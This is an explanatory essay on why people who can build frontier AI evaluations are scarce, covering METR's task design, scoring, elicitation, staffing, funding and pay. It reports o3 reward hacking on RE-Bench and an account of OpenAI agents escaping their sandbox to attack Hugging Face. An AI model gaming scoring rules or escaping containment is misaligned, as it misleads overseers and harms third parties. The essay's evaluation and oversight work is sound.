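# Why people who can build frontier AI evaluations are scarce

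## What building a frontier model evaluation involves, and who does it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including the tasks, the scoring and the interpretation of the scores. The evaluations that concern officials and safety researchers test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking into computer networks, and for misbehaviour, such as cheating or working around human oversight. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many frontier developers have committed to using such measurements to choose their safeguards. Much of the work is therefore pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to the public.

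Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed, reusable sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, and someone then has to build a harder one. An evaluation builder, or "evaluator", is a person who can design, build, run and interpret evaluations of frontier models. The job draws on several trades, which are easiest to see by following a single evaluation from start to finish.

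### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US research non-profit, built one such evaluation, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). It has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, across machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR combines part of HCAST with two smaller sets: RE-Bench, a handful of research-engineering problems that each take about a working day, and 66 tasks that take seconds. It uses the combined set to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time.

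Building an evaluation begins with identifying a risk. METR worries about AI systems that automate AI research, or that copy themselves and run outside human control. Creating a runaway system to test for one would be unsafe, so the evaluator has to work out which abilities the harm would require and find a stand-in for them, in this case long software tasks. This is threat modelling, and it takes knowledge of both AI models and the field where the harm would occur. If the stand-in is poor, scores are not good evidence of either danger or safety. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that METR's tasks involve no other agents to bargain or compete with, seldom penalize a single mistake, and mostly take place in environments that don't change while the model works. METR rated its tasks on sixteen such "messiness" factors, and Tadepalli gives the average score as 3.2 out of 16. Models did worse on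 the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

Then someone has to write the tasks. An HCAST task consists of instructions, some starter material (code, data, documentation) and a program that scores the result. One task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a tool that simulates financial trades run 30 times faster. Task writers have to assume that a model will take every sentence literally, and even those who know the subject well make mistakes. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. METR also keeps most of the tasks private, since a model that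 was trained on the answers would appear more capable than it is.

Evaluators give the model a sealed computing environment with files and a command line, and a scaffold, a program that provides its tools and returns the result of each action. Building these is software engineering, most of it unglamorous. Guidelines published by METR (2024) list possible faults: a formatting bug cuts off the end of the instructions, the environment restricts the model more than intended, or a time-sensitive run stalls in a queue for the model. Unless evaluators notice such a fault, they will count it as a failure by the model. Environments can also restrict the model too little. Business Standard reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and mounted a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

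Scoring is harder than it looks, and it is where inflated results come from. The scoring program should accept every real solution and nothing else. A model is reward hacking when it uses a loophole to collect points without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in every run of one RE-Bench task. Overall, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests this is because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though it adds that harder tasks or different scaffolds might explain the gap. An evaluator therefore needs some of a security tester's habits, such as looking for ways to beat a scoring rule. The scoring program also takes much more work to build when the answer is a piece of research rather than a number. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research tasks,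 has a separate automated judge for each task, and the most elaborate judges make hundreds of individual checks.

Evaluators also need a human baseline to compare a model's score with, which is the measured performance or time of skilled people on the same tasks. METR finds its baseliners mainly through its staff's professional networks and requires a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience. Candidates must then pass a qualifying task in their field. Baseliners work in the same environment as the model and follow the same instructions. Their screens are recorded, and they may not use AI assistants, although RE-Bench allowed them. Tadepalli reports pay of \$50 to \$100 an hour plus bonuses of \$25 to \$150 an hour. Even so, only 61% of attempts on HCAST succeeded, and 110 of the 189 tasks have at least one successful human run. For the others, METR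 relies on an estimate by someone who knows the task.

Kwa and colleagues report 2,529 hours of expert time across more than 800 attempts at tasks from the three sets. Almost all of that time went to the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, at about four and a half hours each, because the remaining tasks are tiny. At METR's base rates, the total would cost between \$126,000 and \$253,000 before bonuses.

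The value of the money spent on human baselines depends on how well the experiment is designed, which calls for training closer to psychology than to computing. METR's bonuses gave contractors a reason to make a quick guess or give up early and move on to a task that paid better. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners the way they do for models and got about an hour and a half, although the contractors could be paid for up to eight hours a task. They regard that figure as an artefact of the incentives. The choice of people matters at least as much. On a handful of real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the standard for "as good as a human" can vary greatly with whom the evaluator hires.

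The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, retries or further training. Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator practises on one set of tasks, the development set, and measures on another. The evaluator sorts each failure on the practice tasks by cause. Some failures are spurious and a small fix would cure them, as when the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Some are real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Others fall in between, because a fix helps on one kind of task and hurts on another. The evaluator corrects the spurious failures and lets the real ones count. Telling them apart takes long experience with how models behave, and METR itself called its rules "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

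Too little tuning of the scaffold makes a capable model look weak, and in a safety test it is more dangerous to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. The size of the effect varies. When METR moved its suite from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's testing body, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. Two did significantly better under the old software, although nobody had set out to handicap them under Inspect. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was 9.2 minutes under the old software and 6.0 under Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes under the old software and 78 under Inspect. The error ranges overlap heavily, and METR judged the change of software a small part of the overall shift in its estimates. Too much tuning also does harm, because a scaffold fitted closely to the practice tasks may do worse on the real ones.

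After the runs, people read transcripts of the model's steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs for each task, about a thousand in all. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious transcripts, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The final result alone can mislead. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which only the sequence of steps reveals. A reviewer must know the subject well enough to tell an ingenious shortcut from a cheat, and have the patience to make that judgment hundreds of times.

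Statistics come in at the end. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that the data are a table with a row for each attempt, listing the model, the task, whether the attempt succeeded, and the human time. The fit does not use the time the model took.

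Kwa and colleagues test how much their estimate depends on the choice of tasks by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculating it each time. The resulting ranges are wide. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Publishing only the estimate would imply more precision than the data support. Mistakes in the fitting can also change the results, and in March 2026 METR corrected one that had affected its measurements.

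Finally, the evaluator writes a report. In its guidelines, METR asks the evaluator to read every test run that fell short of the best score and describe why the model failed. The evaluator must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, which is hard to do honestly without having tried to improve it. Reports on unreleased models also involve legal constraints. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

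### Running a benchmark and building one

Someone who runs an existing benchmark already has the tasks, environment, scoring program and human times, and Inspect is free to use. They still have to connect the model, choose a scaffold, launch the runs and check them. METR estimates that its thousand or so runs should take about a day in theory. In practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review the flagged runs. Running a benchmark well therefore takes skill, but an engineer who is used to working with language models already has much of that skill and can learn the rest from a suite that somebody else has debugged.

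The builders of an evaluation start without an answer key. The tasks and judges in *Mind2Web 2* took at least 1,000 hours of human labour for 130 tasks, or nearly eight hours each. Some builders leave out the expensive parts. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, takes its human times from the editing history of documents and reports no controlled human baseline. It estimates that one would cost only \$4,950, based on 110 tasks of about three hours each at \$15 an hour. METR pays its baseliners several times that rate.

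A team can divide these trades among its members, but the decisions interact. A scoring rule that the model can read invites cheating. Paying human testers a bonus for speed shortens their completion times, which changes the measured time horizon of every model on the chart. At least one person on the team has to foresee these effects before the money is spent. METR's *Careers* page lists a coding screen, take-home work tests and an in-person trial of about two days, which suggests that a degree or job title is a poor guide to whether someone can do the work.

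People who can build evaluations stay in demand because models keep saturating the existing ones. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, and its progress report for February already described the new version as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). The replacement tasks have to be longer, which makes them harder to build and to time. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that it expects to take a human eight hours or more. More staff who can run the old suite would not fill that gap. This argument rests on the nature of the work rather than a headcount, but it is a strong reason to treat building evaluations as a scarcer skill than running them.

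### Who employs evaluators

AI companies test their own models, and so do two government bodies whose names have changed. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American body, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, MeriTalk reported. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. That change followed a late September executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

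NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the American centre's main duties as making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for national-security risks. The centre has no permanent head and a budget of \$10 million a year, which Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside government that test models they did not develop. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. Commercial firms such as Vals AI and EquiStamp also sell or publish evaluations.

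| Employer | Evaluation work | Latest staff count |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others) | Test their own models before release and during internal use | Not known for evaluation teams |
| UK AISI | Tests leading models before and after release; maintains Inspect | More than 100 technical staff (AI Security Institute) |
| CAISSI | Tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assesses foreign models | Not known |
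| METR | Measures autonomous capabilities; assesses the risk of losing control of AI systems | About 35 in September 2026 (Business Standard) |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models covertly work against their developers | Not known |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps | Not known |
| Vals AI | Compares models on professional work such as law and finance | Not known |
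| EquiStamp | Builds and runs evaluations under contract | Not known |

These counts are upper limits on the number of people who build evaluations, because UK AISI's technical staff also work on safeguards and on methods for controlling AI systems, and METR's 35 includes all its employees. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and its chief executive says it now struggles to hire researchers despite having the money.

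Teams this small soon run short of staff. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR has placed six people, about a sixth of the organisation, at Anthropic. METR has also agreed to carry out two further assessments at OpenAI.

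## How to tell whether evaluators are in short supply

METR seems to have a shortage of evaluators, since it can assign six people to Anthropic only by taking them off other work. But people in AI evaluation use "shortage" for three different problems, and the remedy for one may not help with the others.

In a hiring shortage, an employer has funded posts but cannot fill them at the going wage, because the people who can do the work hold other jobs and would move only for a better offer. In a funding shortage, capable people would take the jobs, but nobody has the money to create them. In a skills shortage, plenty of people apply but few can do the work. Higher pay can end a hiring shortage, and grants can end a funding shortage. A skills shortage lasts until somebody trains more people, and raising pay in the meantime mostly moves the same few people between employers.

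### The signs of each shortage

Employers who complain of a shortage usually point to long vacancies, rising pay or work they had to turn away. These signs differ depending on the cause.

| Sign | Hiring shortage | Funding shortage | Skills shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancy times | Long, because candidates pass the tests and then decline the offer | Short, because good candidates compete for the few posts | Long, because many apply and few pass |
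| Pay | Employers raise it, and the posts then fill | Flat, because employers can choose among good candidates | Rises, but employers win staff mainly from each other |
| Work turned away | Yes, with money in the bank | Yes, because nobody will pay for it | Yes, with money in the bank and a pile of applications |

When an organisation turns down requests for testing, demand exceeds its capacity, but the refusals don't show why, because every kind of shortage can cause them. Vacancy times are more useful, since a funding shortage alone is unlikely to explain posts that stay open for months. To tell a hiring shortage from a skills shortage, a hiring lead has to know at which stage of the hiring process candidates drop out.

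Three employers could each receive 300 applications and hire four evaluators, yet be short of evaluators for different reasons. At the first, only four applicants pass the work tests and all four accept offers, which is a skills shortage. At the second, 40 pass but 36 prefer an AI company's offer, which is a hiring shortage. The third has 40 good candidates but a budget for only four, which is a funding shortage. Telling these shortages apart requires records of how many people applied, passed each stage, received offers and refused them, along with the reason for each refusal.

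Even those numbers depend on the employer's own standards. A work test that rejects capable people makes skilled people look scarce, and so does refusing to take trainees. A hiring lead could check how rejected candidates fared in similar jobs elsewhere before concluding that there is a shortage.

### METR's money and its vacancies

The best-known claim of a shortage comes from Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive. She told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but that the supply of talent limited its growth, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. She said METR would ideally be many times its size. Her colleague Neev Parikh said that a lack of people already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about models' internal reasoning, and that he would be glad to see ten times as many people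 in the field. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help understanding or testing AI, and Barnes said there was far more work than METR could cover.

Barnes has an interest in attracting applicants, but a charity that depends on donations gains little by saying that money is not its problem. That makes the claim more credible than an employer's usual complaint about a shortage of workers.

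METR's funding also appears to have grown faster than its staff. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about \$71 million over six months, against contributions of \$13.6 million in all of 2024, CNBC (2026) reported. The first figure counts promises and the second counts contributions in a tax filing, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. As a rough illustration, if each employee costs METR \$500,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the 2024 contributions would have covered 27 people for a year, not far from the 20 it employed that March. The new commitments would cover 142 person-years, or the August 2026 staff of about 35 for four years.

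By the same arithmetic, METR can afford about 47 people if donors pay out the \$71 million over three years and it raises nothing else. An organisation five times its August size would cost nearly \$90 million a year. METR therefore has enough money for the next dozen hires, but it can grow to "many times" its size only if Barnes is right that donors would give much more.

METR's staff has grown slowly. It had about 30 people when a reporter visited for The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, published in April 2026, roughly ten more than two years earlier. It added another five in the four months to August, and in October CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. The faster growth since the spring is consistent with an organisation that had been short of money and then received some, but the counts are too rough to be strong evidence.

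The time vacancies stay open should help show whether evaluators are scarce, but there is little public evidence. A job board's copy of an advert for a researcher at METR (2026) was still up on 12 June, 94 days after its posting date of 10 March. But the same board still listed a director of operations post at METR (2025), which requires no skill in evaluating AI models, 254 days after its posting date, so a long listing may not mean that evaluators are hard to find. METR may also use one standing advert to hire several people, and the board's records may be unreliable, since it gives METR's size as five employees. Advertised pay is only weak evidence. The top of the range was \$450,000 in a copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and \$503,000 in the postings that Business Insider saw in August, but these may be different jobs.

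The adverts better show the kind of person METR lacks. For its research posts it wants research judgment, research execution and software engineering, though it does not expect every candidate to have all three. The team that studies what models are inclined to do, rather than what they can do, is looking for a leader and will hire other researchers only later, according to *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. One senior vacancy can therefore delay several junior posts that a count of open posts would miss. Location also narrows the field, because METR has its technical staff work in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, although it can probably sponsor a US work visa.

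METR's president, Chris Painter, gave Business Insider a slightly different explanation from Barnes's. He said that METR's salaries are close to those at the AI companies but come without equity, and that more company employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation. He thought the field could then expand very quickly. If he is right, this is a hiring shortage, because many of the missing evaluators already work for the developers. Parikh wants ten times as many people across the whole field, which implies a skills shortage, because moving staff from Anthropic to METR would not change the total. A lack of "talent" can mean either, and the published accounts of the interview don't include figures for how many people applied, passed and turned down offers, which would show which shortage matters more.

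### Money or talent?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer science professor at Brown University, told CNBC in October, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," which sounds like the opposite diagnosis. He asked who is paying evaluators to do their work and said the field needs a viable business model.

Barnes was describing one organisation, probably the most famous in the field, at a time when donors had become eager to support it, whereas Venkatasubramanian was describing the whole field and was partly worried about where its money comes from. An auditor who publishes an unfavourable report on a paying client may lose business. Andrew Freedman, whose policy non-profit Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, expressed a similar concern to CNBC. He fears that evaluators who depend on the large AI companies for revenue will start to approve whatever they see.

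Evaluators need funding that leaves them free to publish bad news, and much of the money in AI does not meet that standard. A funding shortage can therefore persist even though the industry is very rich. The developers could easily pay for every evaluator in the world, but METR does not accept their money. It also refuses donations from frontier AI companies' employees, which rules out many of the rich people who care most about its work, though it does accept free computing from the companies. Anthropic, by contrast, paid for evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. It acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

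Vals AI is the best evidence that an evaluation company with funding can hire quickly. The company grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a \$40 million funding round in August, its chief executive told CNBC. It added about 22 people in less than ten months, roughly twice as many as METR had added in the two years to April. But for its tests of legal and financial work, Vals AI can recruit people who know those fields and have never tried to catch a model cheating. The total also includes any sales and office staff. Its growth therefore doesn't show whether METR could find 22 people who meet METR's standard.

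Barnes's argument is stronger for METR in August 2026. METR had money to hire more staff and had advertised posts at high salaries, but it was still short of people. Venkatasubramanian is probably right about smaller and newer organisations, since few of them can attract donors as METR does. A shortage of money can also lead to a later shortage of people. An organisation that could afford only 20 people in 2024 had little room for trainees, who would now be the experienced evaluators that organisations want to hire.

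METR's next two years should help settle the question. If it still has about 50 employees in late 2027 and a large unspent balance, the supply of people was the real limit. If it has doubled without lowering its standards, it mostly lacked money, and time to spend it, until 2026.

### Why demand jumped in 2026

METR was busy before the autumn. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. In August, METR published its account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to work on the account, and METR took no payment.

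Then the developers began to promise much more. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. It describes a continuing job in which the evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

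Embedded evaluation is a much larger task than pre-deployment testing, which used to mean a short period with a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want it anyway. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A dangerous model may also do damage inside the company long before its public release, and how much damage it does depends on the company's own monitoring. Covering both development and internal use requires evaluators throughout the year, whereas testing a release takes a few weeks.

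On 29 September the White House presented a voluntary accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Six companies have now promised outside scrutiny, up from two, but the accord has no legal force and does not require auditors to be embedded.

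In September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on what their supporters call independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government authorises to check AI companies against safety criteria. One bill sets up a framework for these organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reported that lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia had also taken steps to introduce such bodies. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had proposed similar bodies in July in their FRONTIER Act. A registry gives companies and investors a reason to expect steady work in the field, though it doesn't create jobs by itself. Freedman told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital".

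OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire turned part of this into specific assignments. Apollo will test four claims about covert misbehaviour and publish two reports. METR will carry out two assessments, covering OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and the systems that monitor its models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get the access an employee has. If OpenAI later keeps the full pledge, it will need more of the evaluators' time.

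The supply of suitable evaluators is smaller than a count of skilled people would suggest, because some have ties that call their independence into question. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some third-party evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Gyges points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Those rules would be hard to apply in such a small field, where many people who understand frontier models have worked, lived or studied with the people who build them.

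### How many people would embedded teams need?

Teams of six, like METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, may be too small for the job. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, since they must read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the same arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for, but he did not address team size.

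Krell is reasoning from security audits and has not measured anything at Anthropic, but METR's earlier work there gives him some support. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks inside the company investigating whether AI had sped up its research enough to cross a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. METR's best estimate was that progress had doubled in pace, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If one question takes that long and still leaves so wide a range, six people won't be able to investigate most questions about a developer.

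We can estimate how many people the pledges could require by multiplying the number of developers, the number of teams at each, the number of people on a team, and the share of the year each team is in place. The scenarios below are illustrative, and no company has announced such a plan.

| Scenario | Calculation | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, two teams of six at each, all year | 5 × 2 × 6 | 60 |
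| One team at each developer | 5 × 1 × 6 | 30 |
| Two teams at each, for four months a year | 5 × 2 × 6 × 4/12 | 20 |
| Two teams at each of the accord's six signatories | 6 × 2 × 6 | 72 |
| Two teams of 15 at each of five developers | 5 × 2 × 15 | 150 |

Sixty people is more than METR employed in August or October, even counting staff who do not evaluate models. Just one team at each developer would take 30 people, nearly all of the August staff, and leave almost nobody to build new tests. The calculation also assumes that evaluators spend all their working time inside the companies. If they spend a third of it on leave, training and other projects, the work would require 90 people instead of 60.

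The lowest figure, 20, depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that evaluators move from one developer to the next without a break, although each company has its own systems to learn and secrets to protect. The second is that companies accept only four months of scrutiny a year, the length of Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, although Amodei pledged continuing access. Whether the field is slightly or severely short of evaluators therefore depends heavily on whether "embedded" comes to mean working at a company permanently or for a few months each year.

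Money looks like the smaller obstacle at this scale. At the \$500,000 a person assumed earlier, 60 evaluators would cost \$30 million a year, and METR's new commitments alone would cover more than two years of that if it spent them on nothing else. It is harder to find 60 people who can do the job and whom both the developers and the public would trust. Consulting firms such as Accenture could supply some of them, if their staff can do this work and critics accept a firm the developer pays.

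AI models cannot yet fill the gap either, at least in designing tests. For a capability update in November 2026, METR asked models to propose new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), lists eleven contributors, nearly as many as the METR and Apollo teams at Anthropic and OpenAI put together.

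## How far pay explains the shortage

Money looked like the smaller obstacle to staffing embedded teams at \$500,000 a person, but few employers can spend that much on an evaluator. UK AISI's salaries start at £65,000. Pay strongly influences where evaluators work, but the adverts and staff counts don't fit well with the idea that it explains the shortage. If it did, the employers who pay best would have full teams, and the vacancies would be at those who pay least.

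### What employers advertise

UK AISI publishes its whole pay scale, most recently in *Expression of Interest - Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team*, a mid-2026 open call for people to build and run evaluations. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a job on its Preparedness team, which covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's \$445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, the researcher would track how far AI systems are automating research inside the company, which is close to METR's work. The researcher would also defend models against tampered training data, so the job is only partly evaluation.

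Salaries at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, give an idea of what the wider market pays. Hindustan Times' *This secretive AI startup is paying as much as \$500,000 to employees* takes its figures from the filings that US employers must make when they hire foreign staff on H-1B visas. METR's job adverts go back to 2024, and the later ones include *Research Stream Lead* and *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

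| Employer and post | Date | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, research lead | October 2025 | £65,000–145,000 |
| AI Security Institute, evaluation team | Mid-2026 | £65,000–145,000 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness researcher | May 2026 | \$295,000–445,000 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, technical staff | Early 2025 | \$450,000–500,000 |
| METR, research scientist | 2024 | \$158,000–365,000 |
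| METR, research engineer | 2024 | \$180,000–420,000 |
| METR, evaluation production manager | 2024 | \$209,000–555,000 |
| METR, engineer or scientist | April 2025 | \$158,000–276,000 |
| METR, research stream lead | December 2025 | \$250,000–450,000 |
| METR, researcher | March 2026 | \$250,000–450,000 |
| METR, evaluation execution | August 2026 | \$286,000–503,000 |

The company figures leave out bonuses and shares, and at a company whose value is rising fast, the shares can be worth more than the salary. METR is a charity and has no shares to give, but its figures leave out benefits such as matching retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary. UK AISI's figures leave out a generous pension. A fuller table would also include evaluation posts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete for the same people, and at CAISI and the EU AI Office, which must follow public-sector pay rules.

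The bottom of METR's advertised salary range, which is the better guide to what an ordinary hire can expect, rose from \$158,000 in April 2025 to \$250,000 by December. By 12 June 2026 it had reached about \$286,000, according to a job board's copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a rise of 81% in 14 months. METR had therefore raised its pay well before Barnes complained in August that it could not find enough people. The top of the range is a weaker guide because it depends heavily on the post. It was \$503,000 in 2026, compared with \$365,000 for a research scientist in 2024, but METR was already offering up to \$555,000 in 2024 to the manager of its evaluation work. It was also willing to go much higher than the advertised range for "very experienced and exceptional researchers".

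When UK AISI opened in late 2023, it advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, according to the technology news site The Stack. The top of that range has since risen by only £10,000.

Each UK AISI salary combines a base that follows civil service pay bands with a "technical talent allowance", which the institute adds because the bands are too low to attract AI specialists. In 2023 the post of safeguard analysis lead had a base of £54,710 and an allowance of up to £80,290. The allowance lets the institute pay far more than the civil service normally would, but the institute also offsets ordinary rises in the base by cutting the allowance. Between October 2025 and mid-2026 the base at the highest level rose by £5,835, from £68,770 to £74,605, while the allowance fell from £76,230 to £70,395, so the total stayed at £145,000. The institute pays pension contributions only on the base, so its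 contributions for a senior evaluator rose by about £1,700 a year.

### Four years in government or at OpenAI

Suppose that an evaluator at the top of UK AISI's scale receives an offer from OpenAI's Preparedness team. Over four years, staying in government costs

gap = 4 × (C − G − P) + E

where C is the company salary, G is the government salary of £145,000, P is the government's yearly pension contribution and E is the value of the company's shares over the four years. The pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary, or about £21,600. In May 2026 IBTimes UK converted OpenAI's range to between £233,000 and £352,000, at about \$1.265 to the pound. OpenAI's advertised range doesn't include shares, so the last column assumes a grant worth \$200,000 a year, or about £632,000 over the four years.

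| OpenAI salary | Gap over four years, without shares | Gap with the assumed shares |
|---|---|---|
| £233,000 (bottom of range) | £266,000 | £898,000 |
| £292,500 (middle) | £504,000 | £1.14 million |
| £352,000 (top) | £742,000 | £1.37 million |

At the middle of OpenAI's range, the evaluator gives up the equivalent of about three and a half years of their present salary, even if the shares are worthless. If the shares double, the evaluator gives up nearly £1.8 million. The calculation ignores tax, living costs, pay rises and OpenAI's own pension contributions, and the evaluator might have to move to California. The exchange rate matters less, since at \$1.35 to the pound the gap at the middle of the range would still be about £430,000 without shares.

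Anthropic pays even its temporary safety fellows at a higher rate than UK AISI's highest salary. They receive \$3,850 a week, which IBTimes UK converts to £3,050. Over a full year that would come to about £159,000.

Shares also seem closer to cash than they did when the institute opened. Staff at a private company often can't sell their shares freely, so a cautious person might value them well below the official price. In October 2026, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. OpenAI was also preparing for a listing. An offer from either company now includes shares that the recipient may be able to sell within a year or two, which no government employer can match.

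### Why companies bid so high

Evaluators are expensive because the same skills are useful for building models. Liao (2025) argues in *Why eval startups fail* that this draws talented people out of evaluation. A good evaluation needs high-quality data, which its builder must collect from people or generate with models. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful product, needs orders of magnitude more of the same kind of data, and a lack of good data is one of its main bottlenecks. If each item of data is worth about the same in either use, someone good at producing it creates far more value in post-training.

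The overlap is especially close for AI agents. A developer can turn an HCAST task into a training environment by rewarding the model whenever the scoring program awards a pass. During training, a scoring loophole that would spoil only one test result teaches the model to cheat. Developers therefore want their training environments built by people who have spent years looking for such loopholes.

Post-training can bring in far more money than evaluation. Liao puts the return on a good round of post-training at up to hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, whereas an evaluation company can earn no more than its customers will pay for the evaluation. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI was taking in about \$2 billion a month in March 2026. If better post-training raised that by just 1%, the extra revenue from one month would pay 40 people the top METR salary for a year. Post-training also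 has attractions that higher pay for evaluators would not change. It gives researchers more direct influence over what the models are like, and Liao thinks they find it more prestigious and more interesting.

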